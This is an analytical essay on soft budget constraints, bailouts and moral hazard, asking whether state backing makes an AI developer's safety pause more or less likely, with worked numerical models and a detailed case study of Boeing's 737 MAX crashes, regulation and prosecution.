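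A government's fear of the wider damage from a firm's closure can tempt the firm to perform badly on purpose. Segal (1998), in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint*, considers a monopoly that is worth more to society than it earns in profit, so even a well-meaning government would subsidise it to keep it open. Suppose customers gain 30 from the firm's product beyond what they pay. If the firm spends 10 on better equipment, it makes a profit of 2 after that cost. If it doesn't, it loses 5. The government would rather pay a subsidy than let customers lose the 30. If the firm can obtain a subsidy of 15, it ends up with 10 by not investing, compared with 2 by investing.

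The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, but the firm's failure to invest reduces society's gain from 32 to 25. Segal finds that such losses can be many times larger than the ordinary harm from a monopoly's high prices. A price cap may worsen the problem by softening the firm's budget constraint.

This strategy would be risky for an AI developer with strong competitors, since customers could leave before any subsidy arrived. It would suit a developer whose government wanted a domestic supplier at almost any price and had only one to choose from.

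The terms of a rescue also affect what managers reveal. Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries studied banks whose managers know more about their bad loans than regulators do. If managers lose their jobs in a rescue, they may hide losses by extending loans that borrowers cannot repay, so a government that wants to punish failure may learn about it later. If they keep their jobs, they have a reason to exaggerate the losses and ask for more money than the bank needs.

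### Firms that fail together

A firm's prospects of rescue may depend on how many others are in trouble. Farhi and Tirole developed this idea in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) to explain the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had used short-term loans to fund long-term investments. This was profitable as long as lenders kept renewing the loans, but a bank could quickly run out of cash if they refused.

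Governments find it hard to help only the banks that need it. If the central bank cuts interest rates, for example, borrowing becomes cheaper throughout the economy. Some of that money goes to poor investments, and banks may conclude that they can safely take the same risks again. Much of this harm is the same whether the policy saves two banks or twenty, so a government will accept it only when enough banks are in danger.

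Suppose there are ten banks. A general rescue has a fixed cost of 30 and brings a benefit of 4 for each bank it saves. The government will rescue eight failing banks, because the benefit is 32, but not seven, because the benefit is only 28. Each bank earns 5 if it borrows cautiously. If it takes the risk, it earns 8 when it can count on a rescue in a crisis and only 2 on average otherwise.

If the other nine banks are cautious, a bank that takes the risk will fail alone and earn 2, so caution is better. If the other nine take the risk, a rescue is certain, and the cautious bank earns 5 while its rivals earn 8. In Farhi and Tirole's words, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Both situations are stable, and the banks can reach the dangerous one without conspiring.

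In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks also choose risks that are as alike as possible. If the government helps only when many banks are in trouble, each bank wants its bad years to coincide with everyone else's. This reverses a standard result in finance, that a firm would normally like its good years to come when others are doing badly.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking large banks into smaller ones would bring no benefit, because many small banks that make the same bet are as hard to abandon as a few large ones. This does not contradict Dewatripont and Maskin, who recommend dividing the funders, because Farhi and Tirole consider dividing the firms that need funds while the government remains the only rescuer.

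A similar process may have slowed reform in formerly communist countries. In a model by Enrico Perotti, which Maskin and Xu describe, the government restricts bank credit to discipline firms. Firms that have not reformed then let customers who are short of cash buy on credit. As more firms approach insolvency, a general bailout becomes more likely, and even firms that could have reformed wait for it, so the attempt to harden budget constraints delays reform.

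AI developers share suppliers and investors, so they could already fail together. If managers expected a rescue only in a general collapse, they would also have less reason to avoid the risks their rivals were taking.

### How strong is the evidence?

Farhi and Tirole's article shows how exposed banks were before 2008. Many had set up separate investment companies and promised them emergency cash. These companies had almost no capital of their own and funded themselves with loans of less than a month on average. In January 2007, the short-term debt of Citibank's companies equalled 77.4% of the bank's equity (the value belonging to its shareholders), and for ABN Amro the figure was 201.1%. Ordinary customers' deposits, usually a steadier source of funds, fell from 58% of American commercial banks' liabilities in 2002 to 52% in 2007. The rescue was broad, as the theory would predict. By March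 2009 the US Federal Reserve's assets had tripled from their 2007 level, to $2.7 trillion.

These numbers fit the theory but do not test it directly. Banks might have taken the same risks because they underestimated them, or because gaps in the capital rules made them profitable. Farhi and Tirole acknowledge both possibilities, and argue that the expectation of rescue would amplify their effects. If some banks take too much risk by mistake, a general rescue becomes more likely, which gives better-informed banks a reason to take more risk too. A more convincing test would compare similar firms after something outside their control had changed the chance of rescue for only some of them.

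Maskin and Xu say that a substantial empirical literature supports treating soft budget constraints as a failure of commitment. They also point to China, where the central government had given local governments control of taxes and spending even before the reforms of the late 1970s. Local governments had limited money for loss-making firms, and they competed for outside investment by building roads and other infrastructure, which left less for bailouts. The comparison with other formerly planned economies is suggestive, but China also differed from them in many other ways.

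There seems to be good evidence that soft budget constraints existed and did harm in socialist economies. It is less clear how much the prospect of rescue changes the behaviour of a profitable private company, which has other reasons to avoid losses. For example, its managers may own shares that would become worthless in a rescue.

### When a rescue is the right decision

The most serious objection to refusing a rescue is that it destroys value. In the example used to explain why rescues happen, once the bank has lost the first 10, finishing the project creates value of 4, which is lost if the bank refuses. Refusing is justified only if it deters other managers from starting bad projects. Each bad project deterred saves 6, so deterring one would be enough. But if managers treat the refusal as an exception, the bank gives up 4 and gains nothing.

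The case for rescue is stronger when closing a firm would hurt other people. In research that Maskin and Xu summarise, Klaus Schmidt and Monika Schnitzer found that selling state-owned firms quickly gives managers a strong reason to improve them, but also brings bankruptcies and layoffs. The best policy depends on the balance between the incentive to improve and these harms.

Some projects that lose money for their funder may still be worth starting. If a project costs 20 and returns 14 to the funder, society benefits overall when workers and others gain more than 6 from it. Dewatripont and Maskin accept this but note that the funder cannot collect those gains, so whether the project is desirable depends on how much weight society gives to each party. Governments that support AI developers often appeal to such benefits, including national security. These benefits are real but hard to measure,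 so a developer could use them to justify almost any loss.

### What the theory covers

Kornai (1998), in *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, calls the analysis of soft budget constraints a theory of exit, or more precisely of how organisations end. It concerns a funder's decision to stop funding an organisation that cannot cover its costs, which is different from stopping a valuable programme because it is dangerous.

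Now suppose that an AI model costs 10 to begin and another 10 to finish, and then earns its developer 30 whether or not anyone supervises the work. Finishing it also risks accidents, with an expected cost to other people of 40. The project should stop, but a funder who cares only about money has no reason to stop it. Ten small banks would fund the second stage as readily as one large bank, because spending another 10 brings in 30. A developer with a hard budget constraint might be especially eager to finish, because it would need the 30 to pay its debts.

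Money that keeps a loss-making company in business could also pay its staff and suppliers during a safety pause. The firms Kornai described could survive without selling their output, but their managers still had reasons to keep producing.

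## Does state backing make a pause less likely or more affordable?

State money could support a developer while it pauses, but it could also cover the developer's losses if it carries on and causes an accident. The argument against state backing is that fines and lost sales deter a developer less if the state will absorb the losses, and that the state has its own reasons to want development to continue. Outsiders know both of these things, the argument goes, so they have little reason to believe a promise to stop. Each step has some support but also faces a serious objection.

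### Would the state pay after an accident?

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing a bailout to a critical industry or relief to the victims of a major disaster. If a government compensates victims but lets the developer go bankrupt, it does not reduce the developer's losses from the accident. Only a rescue that leaves the developer's shareholders or managers better off weakens their reason to pause.

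Such a rescue may never come. Leicht wrote *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* shortly after OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop". The essay compares AI developers with carmakers and Lockheed, which the American government rescued. The carmakers employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, and Lockheed was critical to military production. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where their votes matter less in national elections. Other companies could reuse its data centres, and voters would probably resent a rescue because AI is unpopular. Leicht adds that a crash would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital, because people would ask why it had missed its revenue forecasts.

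Leicht is discussing a financial collapse. An accident would make the developer even less popular, but it might also strengthen the strategic case for keeping the model in friendly hands, since a model capable of causing a catastrophe would be powerful. The government would probably try to save the staff, models and data centres before it helped shareholders. Managers who expected to keep their jobs would then have less to fear from an accident than the owners.

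The expectation of a rescue can matter even if no rescue follows. Leicht thinks OpenAI gains mainly from the impression that it is too big to fail, which reassures business partners and makes officials reluctant to withdraw support. Managers who share this impression may take more risk, and if they are wrong, they would find out only after an accident.

### Would fines and lost sales still deter it?

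Insurance normally creates moral hazard, because companies take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says insurers can respond by requiring safety standards, auditing customers, charging safer ones less, and refusing to pay if a customer was grossly negligent. A state could attach similar conditions to its support, and a developer that had to pass inspections to keep its backing might be more careful than one with no backing.

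This objection is stronger for written guarantees than for implicit ones. A developer with an implicit guarantee has insurance without a premium, an inspection or a list of exclusions. Even commercial insurers find AI hard to monitor, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the safety controls it describes exist.

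Managers also fear harms that money cannot repair. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A promise to cover his company's losses would be worth nothing to him in that event. Yet Anthropic has continued to train more capable models, so fear of catastrophe does not by itself lead a developer to stop, at least while its rivals continue.

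### Does the state want development to continue?

Governments have economic reasons to keep AI development going. David Sacks, for example, warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. Governments also fear foreign rivals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project in which the US government directly controls the most advanced AI development. She warns that if safety tests were inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that adversaries would overtake it.

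On the other hand, the US government has acted against a leading developer more than once. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that on 12 June the government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. It distinguishes this order from a pause that a company governs itself, which would apply to building the next model and take effect before release. A government can withdraw a product and still want its successor, so these cases are only weak evidence that it would accept a training pause.

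### Would outsiders discount the promise?

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Critics soon questioned the motives behind such calls, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. Critics cited in Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) said a slowdown among the largest companies could also consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up.

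These suspicions concern ordinary commercial motives and would apply equally to a company with no state backing. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges unsettled some startup customers, so not everyone dismissed them. State backing should reduce trust further only if it makes the developer less willing to stop, and some kinds of backing could make it more willing.

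### The case for backing

A developer may sincerely want to pause but be unable to afford it. Its sales could fall while it still owed money for computers, buildings and staff. Without state backing, a developer with little cash might go bankrupt, and its managers would know this when they decided whether to pause. A state could remove this obstacle by covering part of the cost. For example, the French state-owned electricity company EDF halted reactors for safety checks and survived the losses.

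The argument seems stronger for small developers than for the richest ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some expenses, was 11% in the third quarter, which implies operating costs of about $15 billion that quarter. At that rate, $131 billion would cover more than eight quarters without any sales. Anthropic's costs may well rise as its computing commitments fall due, but a pause in training would not end its sales.

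Anthropic is more at risk of losing its lead than of running out of money. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow development of its most capable models unless the whole industry does. The state can replace revenue lost during a pause, but it cannot easily restore a lead lost to a competitor in that time.

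Backing large enough to protect that lead could help more. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. If one developer gets computing cheaply enough, its rivals can barely compete, so it can spend heavily on safety and still win. The probability of a safe outcome then approaches 1.

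Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing used for them, and a 1% gain in performance reduces the odds of a safe system by 2%. A developer that doubles the computing it uses for both cuts those odds by about 29%. Help for a whole industry, such as quicker permits for data centres, resembles a price cut for every developer. In this model, such a cut reduces safety if higher performance makes safety hard enough to achieve.

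Jensen and colleagues' optimistic result also requires that the subsidised developer suffer some loss itself if disaster strikes. A state that paid for the computing and then covered the damage as well would undermine this condition. The developer must also be far ahead of foreign rivals, which no single government can guarantee.

Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar advantage in a single government project. It could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic company would gain by ignoring them. The project would still face rivals abroad.

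### A model of the developer's choice

Whether backing helps depends on which losses the state covers. The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers. A pause costs the developer C. If the developer continues, it faces a probability p of an accident that would cost it L. The state covers a share a of pause costs and a share b of accident losses. Assume that a pause removes the danger and that the developer cares only about money. It pauses when

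p(1 − b)L > (1 − a)C.

The left side is the loss the developer expects if it continues, and the right side is what it pays to pause. Let C = 20, L = 300 and p = 0.1.

| What the state covers | Developer's expected loss if it continues | Developer's cost of pausing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | Pause |
| Half of accident losses | 15 | 20 | Continue |
| Half of accident losses and half of pause costs | 15 | 10 | Pause |
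| Half of pause costs | 30 | 10 | Pause |

State backing stops this developer from pausing only when the state covers a much larger share of accident losses than of the cost of pausing. If the state covers half of accident losses, it can get the developer to pause again by covering slightly more than a quarter of the cost of pausing. If it covers the same share of both, and that share is less than 100%, the developer makes the same choice as it would without backing, because both costs fall by the same proportion.

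State backing can also cause a pause that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the next model is half as dangerous, so p = 0.05. An unbacked developer continues because pausing would cost it 20, more than the 15 it expects to lose from an accident. If the state covers half of pause costs but no accident losses, pausing costs the developer 10, so it pauses.

The inequality leaves out the risk of running short of cash. If the developer in the more dangerous model has only 15 in cash, a pause costing 20 would certainly bankrupt it, while continuing carries only a 10% chance of an accident. It may therefore continue, even though pausing is still cheaper on average. If the state pays half the bill, the developer can pause and survive. A private lender could also provide the missing 5, but lenders may avoid a company that has just stopped its main project.

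US government support for AI developers probably covers accidents more generously than pauses. An accident creates an emergency, with victims who need help and suppliers who may not get paid. A voluntary pause creates much less pressure for a rescue, since the developer can end its losses by resuming work. In November 2026, the White House requested limits on liability for cybersecurity incidents, which would widen this gap.

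When the state fully owns a developer, it bears nearly all the cost of both a pause and an accident, so the company's managers have little financial reason to prefer one over the other. Their decision depends mostly on what the state wants.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Even without a rescue, a developer cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that cannot pay the full damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he cannot pay more. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose at most $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

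Suppose that an accident in the pause model would do 600 of harm but the developer owns only 300, which is why L is 300. If the developer owned only 150, it would expect to lose just 15 by continuing and would refuse to pay 20 for a pause. It would act like the larger developer with half its accident losses covered by the state, even though the state had promised nothing, and the victims would bear the loss instead of the state.

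This weakens the contrast between backed and unbacked developers. Disaster relief for harm beyond a developer's assets does not make the developer more reckless, because it would not have paid for that harm anyway, but a rescue that lets it keep its assets does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence that the problem occurs in practice, drawn from research on environmental damage.

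A company as valuable as Anthropic can pay for most accidents, but perhaps not for a severe pandemic or a major attack on infrastructure. Much of its market value also depends on future profits, which an accident could destroy before victims were compensated. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

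The legal standard also affects how much a developer with limited assets will spend on safety. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a pause costs 20 and lowers the probability of an accident from 0.1 to 0.05, and liability for an accident would take all 300 of the developer's assets. Under strict liability, pausing saves the developer 15 in expected damages, which is less than the pause costs. If a court would treat failure to pause as negligence, pausing removes the developer's liability and saves it 30. Shavell therefore finds that the negligence rule gives stronger incentives for care, though a developer with very few assets would still ignore it.

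Such a developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he could not have paid himself. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this weakens the incentive to reduce risk if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

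Trout proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. In the pause model, a fee equal to the full expected harm would be 60, so the developer would prefer to pause at a cost of 20. But the fee must reflect the danger. The American government once based nuclear operators' fees on their plants' power output, which gave them no reason to run a given plant more safely. Trout also notes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe. A fee could still deter the developer, because the government would collect it before the training run.

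### The state's choice

Now suppose the state must also agree to a pause. It counts the full harm of 600, so with p = 0.1 it expects harm of 60 if the developer continues. If it covers half the cost of the pause, it pays 10. It also loses whatever it gains from having the leading developer, which may include military advantage, tax revenue and influence over other countries.

If the state values staying ahead at 40, it loses 50 in total by pausing. This is less than the expected harm of 60, so it allows the pause. If a foreign rival then narrows the gap and the value of staying ahead rises to 70, the state would lose 80 by pausing, so it refuses, even though the danger has not changed and the developer would still prefer to stop.

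The state's promise to allow a pause is therefore time inconsistent, like the government's vow on the flood plain. Staying ahead is likely to be most valuable in a close race, which is also when developers are most tempted to hurry. If the rival agreed to pause at the same time, the state would have much less to lose, but it would need a way to check that the rival had stopped.

The state could block the pause without issuing an order. If it declined to pay half the cost of pausing, the developer's cost would return to 20. The state would still cover half of the developer's accident losses, so the developer would expect to lose only 15 by continuing and would choose to continue. A government can withhold money for a pause while the race is close, but it will find it much harder to refuse help after an accident.

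## Who made Boeing stop when its aircraft were unsafe?

Boeing, the largest American plane maker and a major military supplier, is a national champion owned by private investors. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. What happened before and after the crashes helps show whether a company with strong state backing stops when its product is dangerous, and who stops it if it doesn't.

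### From the first crash to the grounding

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. Its larger engines could make it unstable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushes the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the aircraft towards the ground even when it was flying normally.

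A Lion Air crew in Indonesia survived this fault the day before the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The pilots struggled with the controls until a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not how the crew had regained control. On 29 October 2018 the same aircraft took off with different pilots. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

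The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could have grounded the MAX at that point. Instead it sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond. In December the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

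China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA, which followed on 13 March. The FAA may have been reluctant to act against a national champion, or it may have been waiting for better evidence, since it acted after finding similarities between the two crashes. The foreign governments also had less to lose. The EU is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and China was developing its own airliner.

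Foreign regulators could pressure Boeing because airlines need permission to fly in each country's airspace. They could also keep an American AI model out of their markets, but they could not stop its developer from training the next one.

Boeing kept building the MAX for about ten months after the grounding, storing aircraft it could not deliver. It halted production only in January 2020 and restarted that May. The halt was Boeing's own decision, but by then the company had hundreds of undelivered aircraft and a strong commercial reason to stop. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it obeyed a pause on releases but kept training models until it ran short of money or computers.

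The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 after a 20-month grounding, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The Senate Commerce Committee found that, before this decision, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

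The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. At Boeing, these employees check whether the company's designs comply with FAA rules. The FAA supervises the programme and keeps overall responsibility for approving the aircraft. Delegation saves the agency from having to employ enough engineers to check every part, and the manufacturer's staff usually know the design best, but it also means that Boeing employees check their colleagues' work.

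In 2016, one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that his colleagues dismissed some of his concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly. He did not pass his concerns on to the FAA.

Boeing also had test results showing that one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the result. The law did not require it to, but the committee thought it should.

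Several FAA officials documented cases in which the agency's managers overruled its own experts' objections to a Boeing design at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason that staff did not report problems.

The committee also found that Boeing had tried hard to cut costs, keep the MAX on schedule and avoid slowing its production line, and that these efforts had endangered passengers in several instances.

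The House report's conclusions about delegation have support beyond the Democratic staff who wrote it. Auditors reached similar conclusions, and a Republican chairman ordered the Senate investigation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. But it also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. If so, stricter compliance with that process would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

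None of this shows that Boeing took risks because it expected a rescue. The House committee traced the pressure on Boeing to competition from Airbus's new A320neo, and a company without state backing would have felt the same pressure. State backing may have had more effect on the regulator, if FAA managers were reluctant to obstruct an important American company. The inquiries document the managers' deference to Boeing much better than the reasons for it.

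AI developers also do most of their own safety testing. If a government relied on a developer's staff to decide whether a model had met the trigger for a pause, it would face the same problem as the FAA, even if every employee acted honestly.

### Why Boeing turned down public money

The MAX was still grounded when the pandemic began. In the first quarter of 2020, Boeing lost $641 million and used $4.3 billion of cash, according to Army Technology. It asked the government for at least $60 billion in loans for American aerospace manufacturers, including itself. The watchdog group POGO objected that bailouts should not go to companies that put profits and shareholders ahead of public safety.

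The government was willing to help. President Trump said, "We can't let anything happen to Boeing", and Congress created a $17 billion loan programme for companies critical to national security. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said it was designed with Boeing and General Electric in mind (Bloomberg News, *U.S. Treasury said to weigh safeguarding US$17B in aid for Boeing, GE*, 2020).

Boeing never took a CARES Act loan. A loan might have required the company to give the government shares, which its chief executive, David Calhoun, had repeatedly said he did not favour, according to AIN's *Boeing Passes on CARES Act Funding With $25B Bond* (2020). Boeing instead sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors. It had planned to raise $10 billion to $15 billion but received orders for more than $70 billion. Few other companies wanted the government's terms. CBO's *The Treasury's Assistance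 to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* found that the Treasury lent less than $3 billion of the $46 billion available to airlines and national security companies.

The expectation of government support probably helped Boeing sell the bonds. In late March its finance chief had described the credit markets as "essentially closed", but about five weeks later investors were competing to lend to the company. *How Boeing went from appealing for government aid to snubbing it* (Duguid, Franklin and Shepardson, 2020) reports that several investors cited the government's backing of Boeing and the Federal Reserve's support for credit markets, which helped many companies. Boeing partly attributed the demand to federal support programmes.

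But Boeing had to pay more interest than other companies with its credit rating. Its bonds paid 4.5 to 5.93 percentage points above the rate on government debt, while the average for those companies was 3.06. On $25 billion of debt, the difference comes to between $360 million and $720 million a year. Boeing also had to promise higher interest if the two largest rating agencies cut its rating to junk, which means a high risk of default. Lenders who were certain of a rescue would have had little reason to ask for that protection.

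Boeing may still have benefited from expected support despite its high borrowing costs, because it might have paid even more without that support. One investor told Duguid and colleagues that Boeing was "not an investment-grade company by any stretch of the imagination". If he was right, Boeing's costs should be compared with those of lower-rated companies, which were higher than the average for Boeing's official rating.

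Evidence from other companies suggests that any discount was small. *Investor Expectations of Implicit Government Guarantees*, by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, examines American corporate bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. Riskier companies normally pay higher spreads, and the paper finds that this held for large companies outside finance but not for the largest financial institutions, which investors apparently considered too big to fail. However, an average across industries could miss a single exceptional company, and the data end eight years before Boeing's bond sale.

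Government support probably gave Boeing access to money without making it cheap. To measure how much of the support was specific to Boeing, a researcher would need to compare Boeing with a company that had similar finances but no military importance.

Boeing kept some of the benefit of the public programme without accepting its conditions. In June 2020, after the company had turned down the loans, the Treasury considered reserving the $17 billion for Boeing and General Electric in case either needed it later. Similarly, if a government offered an AI developer loans on the condition that it accept inspectors, the developer might use the offer to reassure private lenders, borrow from them instead, and never let the inspectors in.

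Support did not protect Boeing from later financial trouble. By October 2024 it had $52 billion of long-term debt, and during a strike two rating agencies were considering cutting its credit rating to junk (Fortune, 2024). No American company of its size had ever lost its investment-grade rating. The US government did not have to rescue Boeing, which raised more than $20 billion that month by selling new shares. The sale left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

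### A criminal case that never reached trial

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had relied on incomplete information when it decided how much extra training pilots needed to fly the MAX. On the same day, the department and Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would postpone the case and drop it if Boeing kept its promises.

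The department valued the settlement at more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reported that Boeing recorded a new charge of only $743.6 million in its accounts. This equals the fine plus the families' fund, so Boeing had presumably already accounted for the airlines' compensation.

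| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance and safety programmes | No sum in the headline total | At least $455 million |

Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor in 2021. They considered the misconduct the work of specific individuals and not pervasive across the company, according to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. This allowed the department to prosecute Boeing on the original charge.

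In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He later set a trial date, but in May 2025, before the trial could begin, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement. Under it, the department would drop the charge and Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of accepting a monitor.

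The new agreement cost Boeing less than the headline figures. Boeing had already recorded the second fine as an expense in 2024, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) also counts compliance spending from July 2024 onward. The main new payment was the $444.5 million for the families, about $1.3 million for each person killed.

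O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 but criticised the department's reasoning. He pointed out in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that prosecutors had first insisted Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but now trusted it to do so with a consultant Boeing had picked. He called their claim that they might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. He concluded that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety, but the law did not let him refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors about the public interest.

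The department defended the agreement on other grounds, saying that Boeing had made meaningful progress on compliance and would pay the maximum fine, and that the families would get compensation without the uncertainty of a trial. Some families supported the agreement and others opposed it. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the opponents' petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, but held that prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement.

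Boeing's promise to reform had the same weakness as the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. Only the Justice Department could decide whether Boeing had broken the promise, and it could also release the company from the consequences. The department found a breach in 2024 and dropped the prosecution a year later. A safety agreement between an AI developer and a friendly government could fail in the same way, even if it defined the trigger clearly and somebody noticed the breach.

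The criminal case did not prevent Boeing from winning military work. In March 2025, while the charge was still pending, the government chose the company to build its F-47 fighter. Even a conviction might not have prevented the award. According to Fortune (2024), government agencies can hire companies with criminal convictions, and the failed plea deal did not address Boeing's eligibility for government contracts.

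These facts are consistent with prosecutors protecting a national champion, but they do not prove it. O'Connor did not find that the department had acted in bad faith, and prosecutors also make similar agreements with companies that have no military importance.

### The limit on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and later that month capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. The FAA had not grounded aircraft or limited production after the earlier Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. It had evidently become more willing to act, perhaps because of criticism over the earlier crashes.

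For much of 2024 the cap had little effect, because quality problems and a strike kept output below 38 aircraft a month. It constrained Boeing more as production recovered in 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October and approved 47 in May 2026, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). The increase from 38 to 47 would allow Boeing to build 108 more aircraft a year.

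Boeing has had trouble building as many aircraft as it is allowed to. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that production was taking longer to settle at 47 a month because wings were in short supply. Boeing still plans to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. It is also preparing a new assembly line, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in late November that the FAA must complete an audit before deliveries from the line can start.

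A production cap is easier to verify than a vague promise to be careful, because inspectors can count aircraft. The regulator can also raise the cap in steps and check whether quality holds up. But the cap limits only how fast Boeing builds, so the company can comply and still build a defective aircraft.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge the FAA's decisions to raise the cap. After the FAA imposed it, government auditors found oversight weaknesses that made the agency less able to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The increases might reflect better manufacturing, pressure to help an American exporter, or both.

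### Did Boeing escape punishment?

Critics can fairly call Boeing a protected champion. It admitted conduct that prosecutors described as a crime, broke the agreement that spared it a trial, and then got another agreement with weaker supervision. Its criminal fines total $487.2 million, about 2% of what it raised in the 2020 bond sale. Even at the low estimate, the extra interest on those bonds would exceed the fines in less than a year and a half.

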